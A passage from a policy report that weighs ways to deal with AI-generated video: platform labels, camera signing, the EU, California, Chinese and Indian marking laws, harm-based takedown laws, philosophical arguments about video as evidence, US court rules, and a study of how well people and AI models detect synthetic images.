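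Platforms cannot preserve every mark that reaches the internet either. In *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, Mantzarlis (2025) found that saving an AI-generated video on a laptop before uploading it elsewhere removed the metadata that many platforms read, as did cropping it. TikTok planned to add a harder-to-remove watermark to the output of its own tools, but only TikTok can read it, so it would not help YouTube label the same clip.

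The multiplication also treats all clips alike. Someone who forges footage of a massacre has a much stronger reason to remove a mark than someone who generates a cat playing the piano. The average could therefore rise to 24% even if hardly any viewers of the most harmful fakes saw a label.

Detectors could catch some of the clips that go unlabelled. In the first version of the example, 720 of the 1,000 clips get no label. A detector that caught half of them would bring the number of labelled clips to 640, and 192 viewers would notice. But the platform would have to run the detector on real footage too. If one upload in ten were AI-generated, there would be 9,000 real clips to check, and a false positive rate of 2% would put wrong labels on 180 of them.

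It is hard to tell from what platforms publish how many people notice labels. Meta counted over 380 billion label views on Facebook in those 29 days of October 2024 and about 26 million clicks or other actions on the labels, roughly one action for every 15,000 views. But it counted a view whenever its software displayed a label, whether or not anybody read it, and a person can read "AI info" without clicking, so the share who notice could be almost anything above that fraction.

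### Marking real footage instead

Mosseri expects platforms to identify fakes well at first, then get worse at it as AI imitates reality better. Engadget's *Instagram chief* quotes his prediction that "it will be more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media". He suggests that camera makers fingerprint real images by signing them cryptographically when they are taken.

His reasoning has some force. Detectors have to improve whenever generators do, but better generators don't make digital signatures easier to forge. People with real footage also have a reason to keep their signatures, whereas forgers have a reason to remove marks that expose them. Engadget objects that the plan would shift most of the responsibility for authenticity from Meta, which has admitted that it cannot reliably detect AI content, to camera makers.

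The technology writer Om Malik sees an attempt by Instagram to gain power. He is quoted in *What is Instagram's Adam Mosseri really saying in his year-end memo?* as saying that Instagram "wants to be the referee". The two criticisms are compatible, because camera makers could bear the cost of signing while Instagram decided which signatures to accept and how much to promote the posts that had them.

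The spread of HTTPS is an encouraging precedent for such a change. HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website and lets the browser check a certificate for the site's address. In January 2017, Google's Chrome browser began to mark unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the warning to all unencrypted pages. Mozilla found that the encrypted share of page loads in its Firefox browser rose from 46% to 67% during 2017, and to 77% by the end of 2018. The browser did the checking and site owners disliked the warning, so ordinary users did not have to learn any cryptography.

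The warnings were only part of the cause. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit project, had been giving away certificates since late 2015, and Google had announced in 2014 that encryption would slightly improve a site's search ranking. The faster growth came in 2017, before Chrome warned about every unencrypted page, though site owners already knew that Google planned to do so. A comparable effort for video would probably need ordinary phones to sign footage for free, as well as pressure from platforms.

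A harder problem with warning people about unsigned clips is that a clip without a signature may well be real, whereas a page without HTTPS is certainly unencrypted. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 clips are synthetic, that none of those has a valid camera signature, and that cameras have signed 5% of the real ones. A warning on every unsigned clip would appear on 100 synthetic clips and 855 real ones, so about 90% of the warnings would be on real footage. Even if cameras signed 95% of real clips, 45 of the 145 warnings would be on real footage.

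Chrome displayed a padlock on encrypted pages for years before it warned about all unencrypted ones, and by then most page loads were encrypted. Platforms could likewise start with a badge on signed footage and add warnings once signing is common. However, a site owner can install a certificate in an afternoon, but nobody can go back and sign a video that a witness filmed on an old phone in 2019, so some footage would always remain unsigned.

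A badge could also mislead people. Google replaced Chrome's padlock in 2023, after a study in which only 11% of participants understood what it meant. A fraudulent shop can have an encrypted website, just as a signed clip can have a false caption.

Browsers also had the advantage of exchanging the proof directly with the site's server, whereas a clip can lose its signed record on the way to the viewer. Google risked little by warning people about other companies' websites, while a platform would be putting warnings on the videos that keep its own audience watching.

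### Whether platforms can be trusted with the job

Platforms sell advertising around whatever holds people's attention, and a spectacular fake may hold it better than a dull recording. Gizmodo notes that Elon Musk's revenue-sharing programme at X rewarded creators for attention whether or not their posts were true. X's new programme doesn't pay for misleading content or for any post with a helpful Community Note, a correction that volunteers write and rate. This removes some of creators' incentive to post fakes, but X may still earn money from the people who watch them.

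YouTube says that an AI label does not by itself affect how it recommends a video or whether the video can earn money. There is a good reason for this policy, since creators would disclose AI use less often if it lost them viewers. The policy also protects the income YouTube earns from AI-generated video.

Several platform companies also make AI video generators. Google owns both YouTube and Veo, Meta offers AI tools in its apps, and Musk controls both X and the maker of Grok, which he has promoted by sharing AI-generated video. Such a company may be reluctant to make its own product look suspect. On the other hand, it could mark a clip when its tool generates it and read the mark when someone uploads it, without coordinating with anyone else. YouTube makes the labels on its own tools' output permanent. But in a decision on an AI-generated war video, the Oversight Board expressed concern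 about reports that Meta properly labelled only some of what its own AI tools produced.

Defenders of platform rules reply that advertisers will punish companies that let fakes spread. X showed its planned labels at a brand safety summit in New York, which suggests it thinks advertisers care. But advertisers' interests only partly match the public's. X promises to keep advertisements away from posts with a sensitive-media label, such as graphic violence, because companies don't want their names beside such material. A car maker may be happy to appear beside a fake that offends nobody. Pressure from advertisers has also had limited results. Tubefilter (2026) reports that many left X after numerous controversies, and X still does not require most users to disclose their use of AI.

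Users and creators can leave too, and Tubefilter mentions attractive offers to X's creators from rivals such as Bluesky. But leaving usually means giving up an audience that took years to build. If the people who care most about authenticity leave first, those who remain may put less pressure on the platform. Closing an account also doesn't help someone whose face appears in a fake, because everyone else can still see it.

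Private rules are attractive because platforms can make them quickly, but that also makes them easy to withdraw. Twitter began labelling deceptively altered photos and videos in 2020. PetaPixel's *Elon Musk Announces ‘Manipulated Media’ Label on X Images* (2026) reported that in January 2026, after Musk had bought the company and renamed it X, he announced a "Manipulated Media" label with almost no explanation of how it would work. X reserves the right to cancel its payment programme at any time, and the war-footage penalty would presumably end too.

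X's published rules are not entirely consistent either. X's *Civic Integrity* states that the company does not use Community Notes to enforce its rules. But according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators*, X will use notes as one way to identify people who break the war-footage rule.

Outside review can make such decisions less arbitrary. Meta began labelling a wider range of AI content in May 2024, three months after the Oversight Board recommended labels. The Board can also criticise Meta in public. In the war-video case, it found that relying on user disclosures and referrals to Meta's policy staff was neither robust nor comprehensive enough. But Meta can decline the Board's policy recommendations, and YouTube, TikTok and X have no equivalent body.

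Platforms' own figures are a poor substitute for an audit, which would have to measure what the platforms miss. Mantzarlis concluded that platforms seemed to accept missing a good deal. C2PA reports that TikTok has labelled more than 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated, but that could be nearly all of the AI content on TikTok or a small part of it. An outside auditor could estimate a platform's error rates by uploading a few thousand clips of known origin, half of them real. Finding out how many viewers notice the labels would be harder, because the platform holds that data and can refuse to share it.

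## The case for government rules, and what the laws now require

A government can order a platform to hand over data that an outside auditor could only ask for. It can also impose duties on companies that no platform controls, such as the makers of cameras and AI generators. Supporters of regulation want governments to use these powers because fake footage often hurts people who have no dealings with whoever made, sold or showed it.

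*SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes two such cases. In February 2024, fake nude images of 16 eighth-grade students circulated at a California middle school. In Hong Kong, a multinational company lost $25.6 million after a video conference in which everyone except the victim was a deepfake. The students were not customers of the tool that made the images, so they could not punish its maker by taking their business elsewhere.

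Josh Becker, the state senator who wrote California's AI Transparency Act, argues that voters and consumers "deserve better tools to understand what they're seeing online" (Office of Senator Josh Becker, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, 2026). The researchers who drafted the EU's technical rules, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), similarly describe transparency as "fundamental to fostering trust in and integrity of the ecosystem" in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

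The two cases support some kind of regulation more than they support marking. Fake nude images humiliate the people in them even when everyone knows they are fake. In Hong Kong, a mark would have helped only if the conferencing software had checked for it during the call.

A better argument for compulsory marking is that companies may not mark clips voluntarily. Suppose two video generators have 100 customers each, 10 of whom would rather have no mark on their clips. If only one company marks, those 10 switch to its rival, leaving it with 90 customers and the rival with 110. If both mark, or neither does, each has 100. Each company therefore has 10 more customers if it doesn't mark, whatever its rival does, even if both would accept a rule that bound them equally. A law could get both to mark without either losing a customer.

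The example is too simple in two ways. Before the EU or California required it, Google already marked everything its video models produced, so the risk of losing customers doesn't stop every company from marking its videos. And customers who dislike marks can leave both companies for an open-weight model. People with something to hide have the most reason to switch, so a law binding only the large companies would miss many of the clips that most need a mark.

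Companies can also easily abandon voluntary promises, and X could drop its penalty for undisclosed war footage. In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would develop watermarks or similar tools, but they faced no penalty if they didn't. Governments can reverse their policies too. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to develop guidance on authenticating content, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A statute lasts longer because a legislature has to vote to undo it.

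Durable rules are slow to take effect, however. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its marking duties did not apply until two years later. OpenAI launched and closed its Sora 2 product during those two years.

### Hallmarks as a precedent

Governments have long controlled marks of quality on precious metal. An English statute of 1300 required silver to meet the sterling standard, now defined as 92.5% pure, and required the wardens of the goldsmiths' craft to test each piece and stamp it with a leopard's head before it left the maker. From 1478, London makers took their work to Goldsmiths' Hall for testing, hence the word "hallmark". British law still generally forbids traders to describe an article without a hallmark as silver if it weighs more than 7.78 grams. Four assay offices test articles for a fee.

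The problem resembles the one with footage, since most buyers cannot tell sterling from a cheaper alloy by eye. Makers pay the assay offices, as bond issuers pay rating agencies, but the law sets the standard and a public body supervises the offices. Because hallmarks are compulsory, a buyer also has good reason to be suspicious of a heavy "silver" teapot without one.

But silver is easier to police than video. If somebody files the mark off a teapot, an assay office can test the metal again. No equally reliable test exists for a video that has lost its marks, and Bontcheva and colleagues judged detectors that work without a mark too immature to meet the EU's requirements. Officials also can't examine every clip, so AI companies apply their own marks and regulators check on the companies later.

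Silversmiths also want a hallmark because it helps them sell. A hallmark is therefore more like a camera's signature on real footage than an "AI" label.

Since 1906, US federal law has penalised businesses that stamp gold or silver with a false purity, but it does not require an official test of the metal. A similar rule for video would punish people who lied about a clip's origin without requiring anyone to mark it.

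### What the EU requires

Article 50 of the AI Act sets separate duties for providers (the firms that supply AI systems) and deployers (the organisations that use them). A provider must put a machine-readable mark in whatever its system generates and give people a way to detect it. A deployer that uses AI to make a deepfake must tell viewers that AI generated or manipulated it. These duties also apply to companies outside the EU if they offer their systems in the EU or intend people there to see the output.

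The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) is the fullest official interpretation of these duties, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Under the Commission's interpretation, a deployer cannot rely on the provider's mark, because viewers should not need software to learn that they are watching a deepfake.

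Suppose someone uses AI to generate a video of a flooded street in Miami. The firm that supplies the generator has to mark the file. If a news site's staff made the video, the site also has to label it. If a private person made it for fun and posted it, Article 50 does not require anyone to label it, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The Commission's examples of exempt users include individuals who share deepfakes on social media, but someone who regularly earns money from such posts would count as a professional.

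The platform that shows the clip is not a deployer either. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and help viewers detect AI content, but Article 50 does not require them to. The real Jakarta clip with the Miami caption falls outside Article 50 because no AI system generated or altered it.

The exemption for private users seems to have surprised at least one specialist. In *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, Garina (2026) took the draft guidelines to mean that an individual might have to disclose a publicly shared deepfake on a matter of public interest. The final text makes that reading hard to defend for someone acting in a purely personal capacity.

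Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, partly fills the gap. It requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, and lists prominent marking of deceptive media among the measures they may adopt. That provision covers manipulation with any tool, including ordinary editing software. But platforms have some choice over how to reduce the risks, so viewers cannot assume an unlabelled clip has passed a check.

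The Commission interprets "deepfake" broadly. The Act refers to content that resembles "existing" people, places or events, but the Commission includes those that could plausibly exist. An invented company director giving a realistic speech could therefore count, while a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower would not. Content can count even if the deployer does not intend to deceive anyone, and the deployer has to consider whether children or older people in the likely audience might be misled. Routine editing is exempt. Evidently artistic or satirical works still need a disclosure, but it can be made in a way that does not spoil the work.

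Article 50 has no general exemption for open-source systems, but the Commission distinguishes a complete AI system from a model or component that somebody else could build into one. It encourages but does not require the makers of separate models to mark the models' output. A company that turns an open-weight model into a video app becomes a provider and has to mark the app's output. A hobbyist who runs the same model at home for personal use has no duty to label the results.

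The duties began on 2 August 2026, 13 days after the Commission approved the text of its guidelines. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking and detection requirements, but deployers had no extension. Nobody has to label deepfakes made before August.

Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €100 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €3 billion. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with €2 million in turnover could be fined at most €60,000.

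### The Code of Practice

The Act does not prescribe a marking technology. Companies can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice that Bontcheva and colleagues published in June 2026, which the European Commission and a board of member states have since assessed as adequate. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show that it complies in other ways and can expect more questions from regulators.

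For video, the Code normally requires both signed metadata recording that AI generated or manipulated the file and an imperceptible watermark. Anyone with the right software can read standard metadata, but it is easily lost. A watermark is harder to remove but may be readable only with its maker's tool. A provider can use a different method, even a single one, if it proves that the method works at least as well.

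IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, observes that C2PA is the only technology that currently meets the Code's description of signed metadata, although the Code does not name it. This partly supports Ball's worry about lock-in, because lawmakers can leave the method open and still end up directing companies to the only standard that qualifies. But the EU could let companies adopt a better one without amending the Act. The European Commission's AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, according to the Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

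Signatories also have to provide a free way to check for their marks. A fact-checker could submit a suspicious clip, learn whether the tool finds metadata or a watermark, and download a signed, time-stamped result tied to that exact file. The provider must delete the clip as soon as the check is over, unless the user agrees otherwise or the law allows an exception. Smaller providers may charge heavy users, but not journalists, researchers or regulators.

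The free detection tools would be awkward to use if every company had its own. IPTC notes that fact-checkers currently have to upload an image to each provider's system separately. The Code therefore requires signatories to make their detection tools work together by 2 February 2027. Signatories could adopt a common query method, build a shared checking service, or add a public "signpost" to each file that directs software to the right detector.

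A signpost could reduce false alarms as well as save time. Suppose a fact-checker runs a real clip through 20 companies' detectors, each with a false positive rate of 0.1%, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one wrongly reports a mark is

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%

or about 20 times the rate for a single detector. Software that followed a signpost could run just one.

The Code calls for low error rates but sets no maximum, whereas an assay office tests sterling silver against a fixed standard of 92.5% purity. Providers must test their marks against compression, cropping, filming from a screen and deliberate attacks. Until recognised benchmarks exist, they can use their own tests, subject to review by regulators, so two companies could both report good results from tests of very different difficulty. Garina identifies the lack of common benchmarks as one of the Code's unresolved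 problems.

The Code offers deployers a free EU icon built around the letters "AI", though they can use an equivalent. Viewers must be able to see the label without clicking on anything, so a label that appears only in a post's menu, where Meta puts some of its labels for AI-modified content, would not comply. On a video, the label must appear at the start, at regular intervals where possible, and after interruptions such as advertisements.

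### What California requires

California rejected AB 3211 in 2024 but passed Senator Becker's narrower bill, SB 942, which became the AI Transparency Act. The legislature has since amended the Act twice. An Assembly committee summarises the state's plan as marking all AI content as fake, marking much real content as real, and displaying both kinds of information online. The Act therefore covers platforms and camera makers, which Article 50 of the EU AI Act mostly does not.

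| Who has a duty | From | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of publicly accessible AI generators | 2 August 2026 | Put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and offer a free tool that reads it |
| Platforms with more than 2 million monthly users | 1 January 2027 | Look for standard provenance data, show users what it reveals, and avoid knowingly removing it |
| Sites that offer AI models for download | 1 January 2027 | Not knowingly offer a system that fails to add the required disclosures |
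| Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | 1 January 2028 | Add provenance data by default on devices first produced for sale from that date |

The platform, hosting and device duties come from the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025). Its definition of a platform includes search engines, file-sharing services and apps that can send a message to more than 100 people at once. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) reported in August that the Assembly was considering AB 2713, which would rework the platform duties.

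The rule for hosting sites addresses open-weight models more directly than anything in Article 50. If a popular site refuses to carry generators that leave their output unmarked, fewer people will find them. But the site has to know that a model does not comply, and the rule does nothing about copies people have already downloaded.

On 30 September 2026, less than two months after the Act took effect, California enacted SB 1000, which amended it with immediate effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the Act now covers every publicly accessible generator, not just those with more than a million monthly users. The hidden disclosure must identify the provider and the system, give the time of creation or alteration, include a unique identifier, and show whether AI created the content or altered it. It must also be permanent or extraordinarily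 difficult to remove, as far as is technically feasible.

SB 1000 replaced the required "AI detection tool" with a "disclosure verification tool", which can come from a third party. The new name is more accurate because the tool checks for a provider's disclosure and does not have to judge unmarked footage. If it finds no disclosure, the clip may be real, come from another company's generator, or have lost its disclosure.

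The amendment also required disclosures to be compatible with widely recognised standards. AB 853 had required platforms to read provenance data only if it followed such a standard, but SB 942 had not required AI companies to use one. A company could have marked every clip in a format that no platform had to read. Becker told the committee that this could create a "fragmented ecosystem". He also conceded that the 2024 law no longer accurately described the leading marking technologies, which is roughly what Ball would have predicted. Still, the legislature fixed the problem within weeks of the law taking effect.

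Another change removed a duty to let users add a visible label to their AI content. Becker worried that visible labels would make viewers assume that everything unlabelled was authentic. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, an advocacy group, objected that a visible label is the easiest way for consumers to learn where content came from. From January 2027, viewers will depend largely on what platforms display. A platform could comply fully and still have nothing to display if a clip lost its metadata before upload.

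SB 1000 sets deadlines for responding when a company licenses a generator and disables its disclosures. Once the provider knows that an identifiable licensee has done this, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. A notified licensee has 96 hours to restore compliance or stop using the system, and must tell the provider what it did. If the licensee does neither, or does not report back, the provider must report it to the state's attorney general. Together, the deadlines allow up to a week of unmarked output after the provider learns of the violation, and the provider does not have to look for violations.

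The penalties in AB 853 are much smaller than the EU's. Each violation costs $5,000 a day, so one that lasted a year would cost about $1.8 million, or less than 0.002% of revenue for a company that takes in $100 billion. Several violations at once would cost more, but bad publicity or an EU fine is a bigger threat to a large company.

The EU and California rules push companies in the same direction. In the statement from Becker's office, the chairs of the EU's working group on marking credited California's law with an "instrumental role" in shaping their rules. A company that serves both markets can build one system of hidden marks for both and may find it simpler to use that system everywhere.

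### China and India

China and India place more of the work on platforms and users. China's internet regulator and three other agencies issued the *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* in March 2025, and the measures took effect that September. AI services must add visible labels to content that could confuse the public, including a notice at the start of a video. They must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

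Chinese platforms then have to check each file and tell viewers how strong the evidence is. If the metadata shows that AI made the clip, the platform labels it as AI-generated. If the metadata is missing but the uploader declares AI use, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If there is no metadata or declaration but the platform finds other traces of AI, it labels the clip as suspected AI content. These labels give viewers more information than a simple "AI" label, though the last category depends on detectors and will include some real footage.

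People who post AI content in China must declare it, even if they are private individuals, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. A user can ask an AI service for a file without a visible label but must accept responsibility for labelling it, and the service must keep a record for at least six months.

India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. The amendments cover computer-generated or altered audio and video that people are likely to mistake for a real person or event. Services that offer tools for making such content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, add permanent metadata with a unique identifier. Large social media platforms must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answers, and label content they confirm is synthetic. A 2025 draft would have required labels to cover at least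 10% of the picture, but the government dropped that minimum.

Indian platforms that ignore the rules risk losing their legal protection from liability for what users post. This risk could matter more to them than a fixed fine, but it also gives them a reason to label or remove real footage whenever they are unsure whether it is authentic.

| | EU | California | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
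| Must AI firms put a mark in the file? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, where feasible |
| Must someone add a visible label? | Professional users who make deepfakes | No, but platforms must show provenance data from 2027 | AI services and platforms | AI services and large platforms |
| Must platforms check uploads? | Not under Article 50 | For standard provenance data, from 2027 | Yes | Large ones must check users' declarations |
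| Must private users disclose? | Not under Article 50 | No | Yes | Yes, on large platforms |

Only China and India, in other words, would require the private person who posted the Miami flood to say that AI made it.

The United States has no general federal law that requires AI companies to mark their output or platforms to label it. Becker describes California's Act as a response to "the absence of federal leadership". In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order cannot repeal California's Act, but it makes a lawsuit more likely.

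### Rules on origin and rules on harm

Most of these duties depend on how content is made, so a harmless AI video of a street market can need a mark even though a cruel edit made by hand may not. Other laws apply only when content harms someone, and they often cover real footage as well as fakes.

The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. In 2025, Denmark's government proposed a broader right that would let people demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their face, body or voice that others share without their consent, with exceptions for parody and satire.

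The main argument for rules on harm is that they give victims what they need. The students in California needed somebody to take the images down and punish whoever spread them, and an "AI" label would have done neither. The European Commission itself states that a label does not affect whether content is illegal. Rules on harm also work without marking technology and do not restrict people who use AI to make cartoons or advertisements. Even Ball, who opposes mandatory watermarks, favours such rules.

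The burden on harmless creators is a stronger argument against visible labels than against hidden marks, because software can add hidden watermarks automatically. The more serious weakness of marking rules is that people can evade them.

Rules on harm also have gaps. A victim has to find the content before asking for its removal, and thousands of people can watch a clip in 48 hours. These rules work best when the harm is easy to recognise. A platform can usually tell whether an image is sexual, but it may struggle to judge whether a political video is deceptive or satirical, and courts have blocked two Californian laws on election deepfakes. A requirement to record that AI made a clip can be applied without judging whether the clip is deceptive.

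Marks could help enforce rules on harm, but only to a limited extent. They can show investigators which company's system produced a clip, and the company may have records of who used the system. The Commission's guidelines say that the mark itself should record how content was made, not who made it.

Takedown rights also do not help someone whose real footage the public dismisses as fake. A witness who films a police beating needs evidence that a camera recorded it, and removing deepfakes does not provide it. Of the laws described here, only California's rule for cameras and phones is designed to produce such evidence, and it will not cover devices that went on sale before 2028.

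## The case for judging footage one case at a time

People judged recordings long before anyone proposed laws on marking them, largely by asking where a recording came from and whether they trusted whoever vouched for it. Some conclude that courts, newsrooms and viewers should keep doing this, with no single body deciding for everyone what is authentic.

Someone who investigates a clip can check its caption too, which is a clear advantage over marks and labels. Judging case by case also lets the standard of proof vary with what is at stake.

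### Whether video is more than somebody's word

Philosophers disagree about how much society would lose if people could trust a video no more than a person's word. Rini (2020) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that the loss would be severe, because recordings keep testimony honest, partly by exposing some lies after the fact. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, until he had to release a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry.

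Recordings also discourage people from lying in the first place, which Rini considers more important. In 2017 Donald Trump hinted that he might have tapes of his conversations with James Comey, the FBI director he had fired, and then produced none. Many observers found Comey more believable because he had spoken out knowing that a tape might exist.

Rini thinks recordings can do this only because people treat watching one as something like seeing the event, whereas believing a painting means trusting the painter. She mainly fears that public arguments over suspected fakes will teach people to treat all video like paintings. A liar could then dismiss any recording as a deepfake and would have less reason to be careful.

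One objection is that Photoshop did not cause a collapse of this kind. Rini replies that people have been able to check still photographs against video. When a strange photograph that appeared to show Joe Biden nibbling his wife's finger circulated in 2019, a journalist looked for video of the same moment. People who doubt a video have nothing comparable to check it against.

Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, describes the loss as a matter of degree. Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, draws on Brian Skyrms's account of information, in which a signal carries information about an event if it changes the event's probability. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a minister took a bribe, and that if he did, there is a 20% chance that a clip of it will surface. The effect of seeing such a clip depends on how likely one was to surface anyway:

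odds after the clip = odds before × (chance of a clip if he is guilty ÷ chance of a clip if he is innocent)

| Chance of a clip if he is innocent | Probability of guilt after seeing it |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% |
| 1% | 69% |
| 5% | 31% |
| 20% | 10% |

In the last row, the viewer learns nothing from the clip. Fallis meant something like this when he said, in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), that if fakes were cheap and easy to make, video would be "no more evidential, no more probative, than a drawing".

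Even if fakes are easy to make, how far viewers can trust footage depends on how often people make them. In *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, Atencia-Linares (2022) accepts that deepfakes may produce more false positives but argues that the threat to knowledge could still be negligible.

A trustworthy source can also restore most of a clip's lost value as evidence. In the 5% row, suppose a newsroom publishes 80% of the real clips it receives and only 2% of the fakes. It then has a 16% chance of publishing a clip of the bribe if the minister is guilty and a 0.1% chance if he is innocent, so a viewer who sees the clip there can be about 95% sure of his guilt. If the same clip came from an unknown account, the viewer could be only 31% sure. This is the best argument for judging footage by who vouches for it, though it only works for viewers who know roughly how careful the newsroom is.

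Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, denies that video ever had the independent authority that Rini describes. In his view, people have always depended on the photographers, editors and publishers who produce recordings, and on the norms that keep them honest. Those norms were once weak. In 1898, film-makers used toy boats to fake naval battles of the Spanish-American War, and the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "everybody" faked. News photographers later built a profession that treated faking as misconduct, mainly by shaming colleagues and without any new technology for detecting fakes.

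This history is good evidence that trust in recordings can survive a lot of fakery. But professional shame, like a brand's reputation, does little to restrain a stranger with a new account. Habgood-Coote also argued partly from the claim that deepfakes were mostly unconvincing and hard to make, which is no longer true. He seems to be right about newsrooms, but Rini's worry applies better to everyone else.

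### How a US court handles a suspect video

Federal Rule of Evidence 901 requires the side that offers a video to produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what that side says it is. The judge does not have to be convinced that the video is real. For a bystander's video, a witness who was there can testify that it accurately shows what happened. For a security camera that nobody was watching, someone can explain how the system records and stores its footage. The other side can then cross-examine the witness, call an expert and offer contrary evidence, and the jury decides what to believe.

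This is a low standard, and a forger willing to lie under oath may be able to meet it. An honest witness can also vouch for a fake by mistake.

In 2025, a California state court dismissed a housing dispute, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, after the judge concluded that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake. The video appeared to show a real witness giving testimony, but Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the woman's face was blurry, her voice was flat, and she kept repeating the same expressions. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) describes the case as one of the earliest documented examples of a court rejecting deepfake evidence.

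Kolakowski was lucky that the fake was crude, since a newer generator might have left no visible flaws. But courts can also test a video like this one by ordering the witness to appear in person and asking her whether she made the statement.

Courts can also protect real footage from baseless accusations, and nobody has comparable power over the comments under a video on X. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a defence lawyer told the jury, without evidence, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The defence won, but a federal court set aside the judgment because of that argument. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld a ruling that barred a defendant from showing the jury how easy it is to fake a text message, because he had not connected the demonstration to the messages in his own case.

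### The proposed federal rules

Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee that proposes changes to the federal rules of evidence. His *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) sets out two drafts that deal with AI.

Draft Rule 901(c) covers suspected deepfakes. Suppose a cyclist offers a video of a van hitting her, and the driver says that AI generated it. To start an inquiry, he would have to support that claim with evidence from which a reasonable person could find that the video was fabricated, such as a delivery record placing the van in another town. The cyclist would then have to convince the judge that the video was more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than Rule 901 normally sets.

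In May 2026 the committee decided not to propose this rule for now, but to keep working on the draft in case it is needed. It had found few examples of courts facing possible deepfakes. Only fifteen respondents to a survey of federal judges said they had dealt with the issue. The survey covered nearly 1,000 judges, according to Overley (2026) in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*. This suggests that disputes over deepfakes are still rare in federal courts. The survey is weaker evidence of how many fakes reach those courts, because judges cannot report a fake that nobody noticed.

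Draft Rule 707 covers evidence acknowledged to be AI output, such as a detector's score for a video. An expert who relied on the detector would normally have to show that the method was reliable. But a party might instead offer the score through an office assistant who ran the software and cannot explain it. The draft would require that party to meet the same reliability standards, usually by providing an expert.

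The committee published an earlier version of Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. Many commenters thought its term "machine-generated" was too broad, and the American Bar Association considered the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The committee narrowed the draft to AI but held it back for further study, and planned to ask technical experts in autumn 2026 whether either rule was necessary. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect. As of late 2026, neither draft is in force, so federal judges still apply the ordinary rules to suspected deepfakes.

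### Judging evidence by eye

Cross-examination and other evidence matter all the more because people are poor at judging a picture by itself. Tan and colleagues tested this with still photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as pictures of dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. They collected 200 real photographs and used six AI image generators to make one synthetic counterpart each to every photograph, 1,200 in all. They recruited 136 adults, without requiring forensic training, to judge ten real and ten synthetic images each. Four general-purpose AI models judged all 1,400 images.

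The table gives rounded percentages and leaves out "unsure" answers. Gemini 3 Pro Image was the hardest generator for both people and AI models.

| Who judged | Synthetic images called synthetic | Real images called synthetic | Accuracy on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, all generators | 65 | 36 | 65 |
| AI models, all generators | 44 | 0 | 72 |
| People, Gemini 3 Pro Image | 49 | 36 | 56 |
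| AI models, Gemini 3 Pro Image | 6 | 0 | 53 |

The researchers describe people's performance on Gemini 3 Pro Image as indistinguishable from chance. This slightly understates how well people did, because they called only 36% of the real images synthetic, but 56% accuracy is still too low for a court to rely on.

None of the four AI models labeled a real photograph synthetic, so a "synthetic" label from one of them would be worth taking seriously. A "real" label would be very weak evidence, since the models gave it to 94% of the images from the generator whose output was hardest to detect. Using several models would not help much, because they tended to miss the same images, and all four missed the same 39% of the synthetic ones.

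People made some of their worst mistakes on real receipts, calling 51% of them synthetic. They often cited creases and warping as evidence, though both are normal in receipt paper. But they sometimes noticed things that the models missed. One participant rejected a picture of burnt toast with fresh tomatoes, which all four models had classified as real, because nobody would serve the two together.

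Participants could not zoom in, question a witness or read a case file, and the study did not test judges or jurors. Its results give courts good reason to consider evidence beyond the picture, but they do not measure how well courts judge with that evidence.

### How a newsroom checks a clip

Journalists also try not to depend on how a clip looks. Suppose a news desk receives the video of the Jakarta flood with its caption about Miami.

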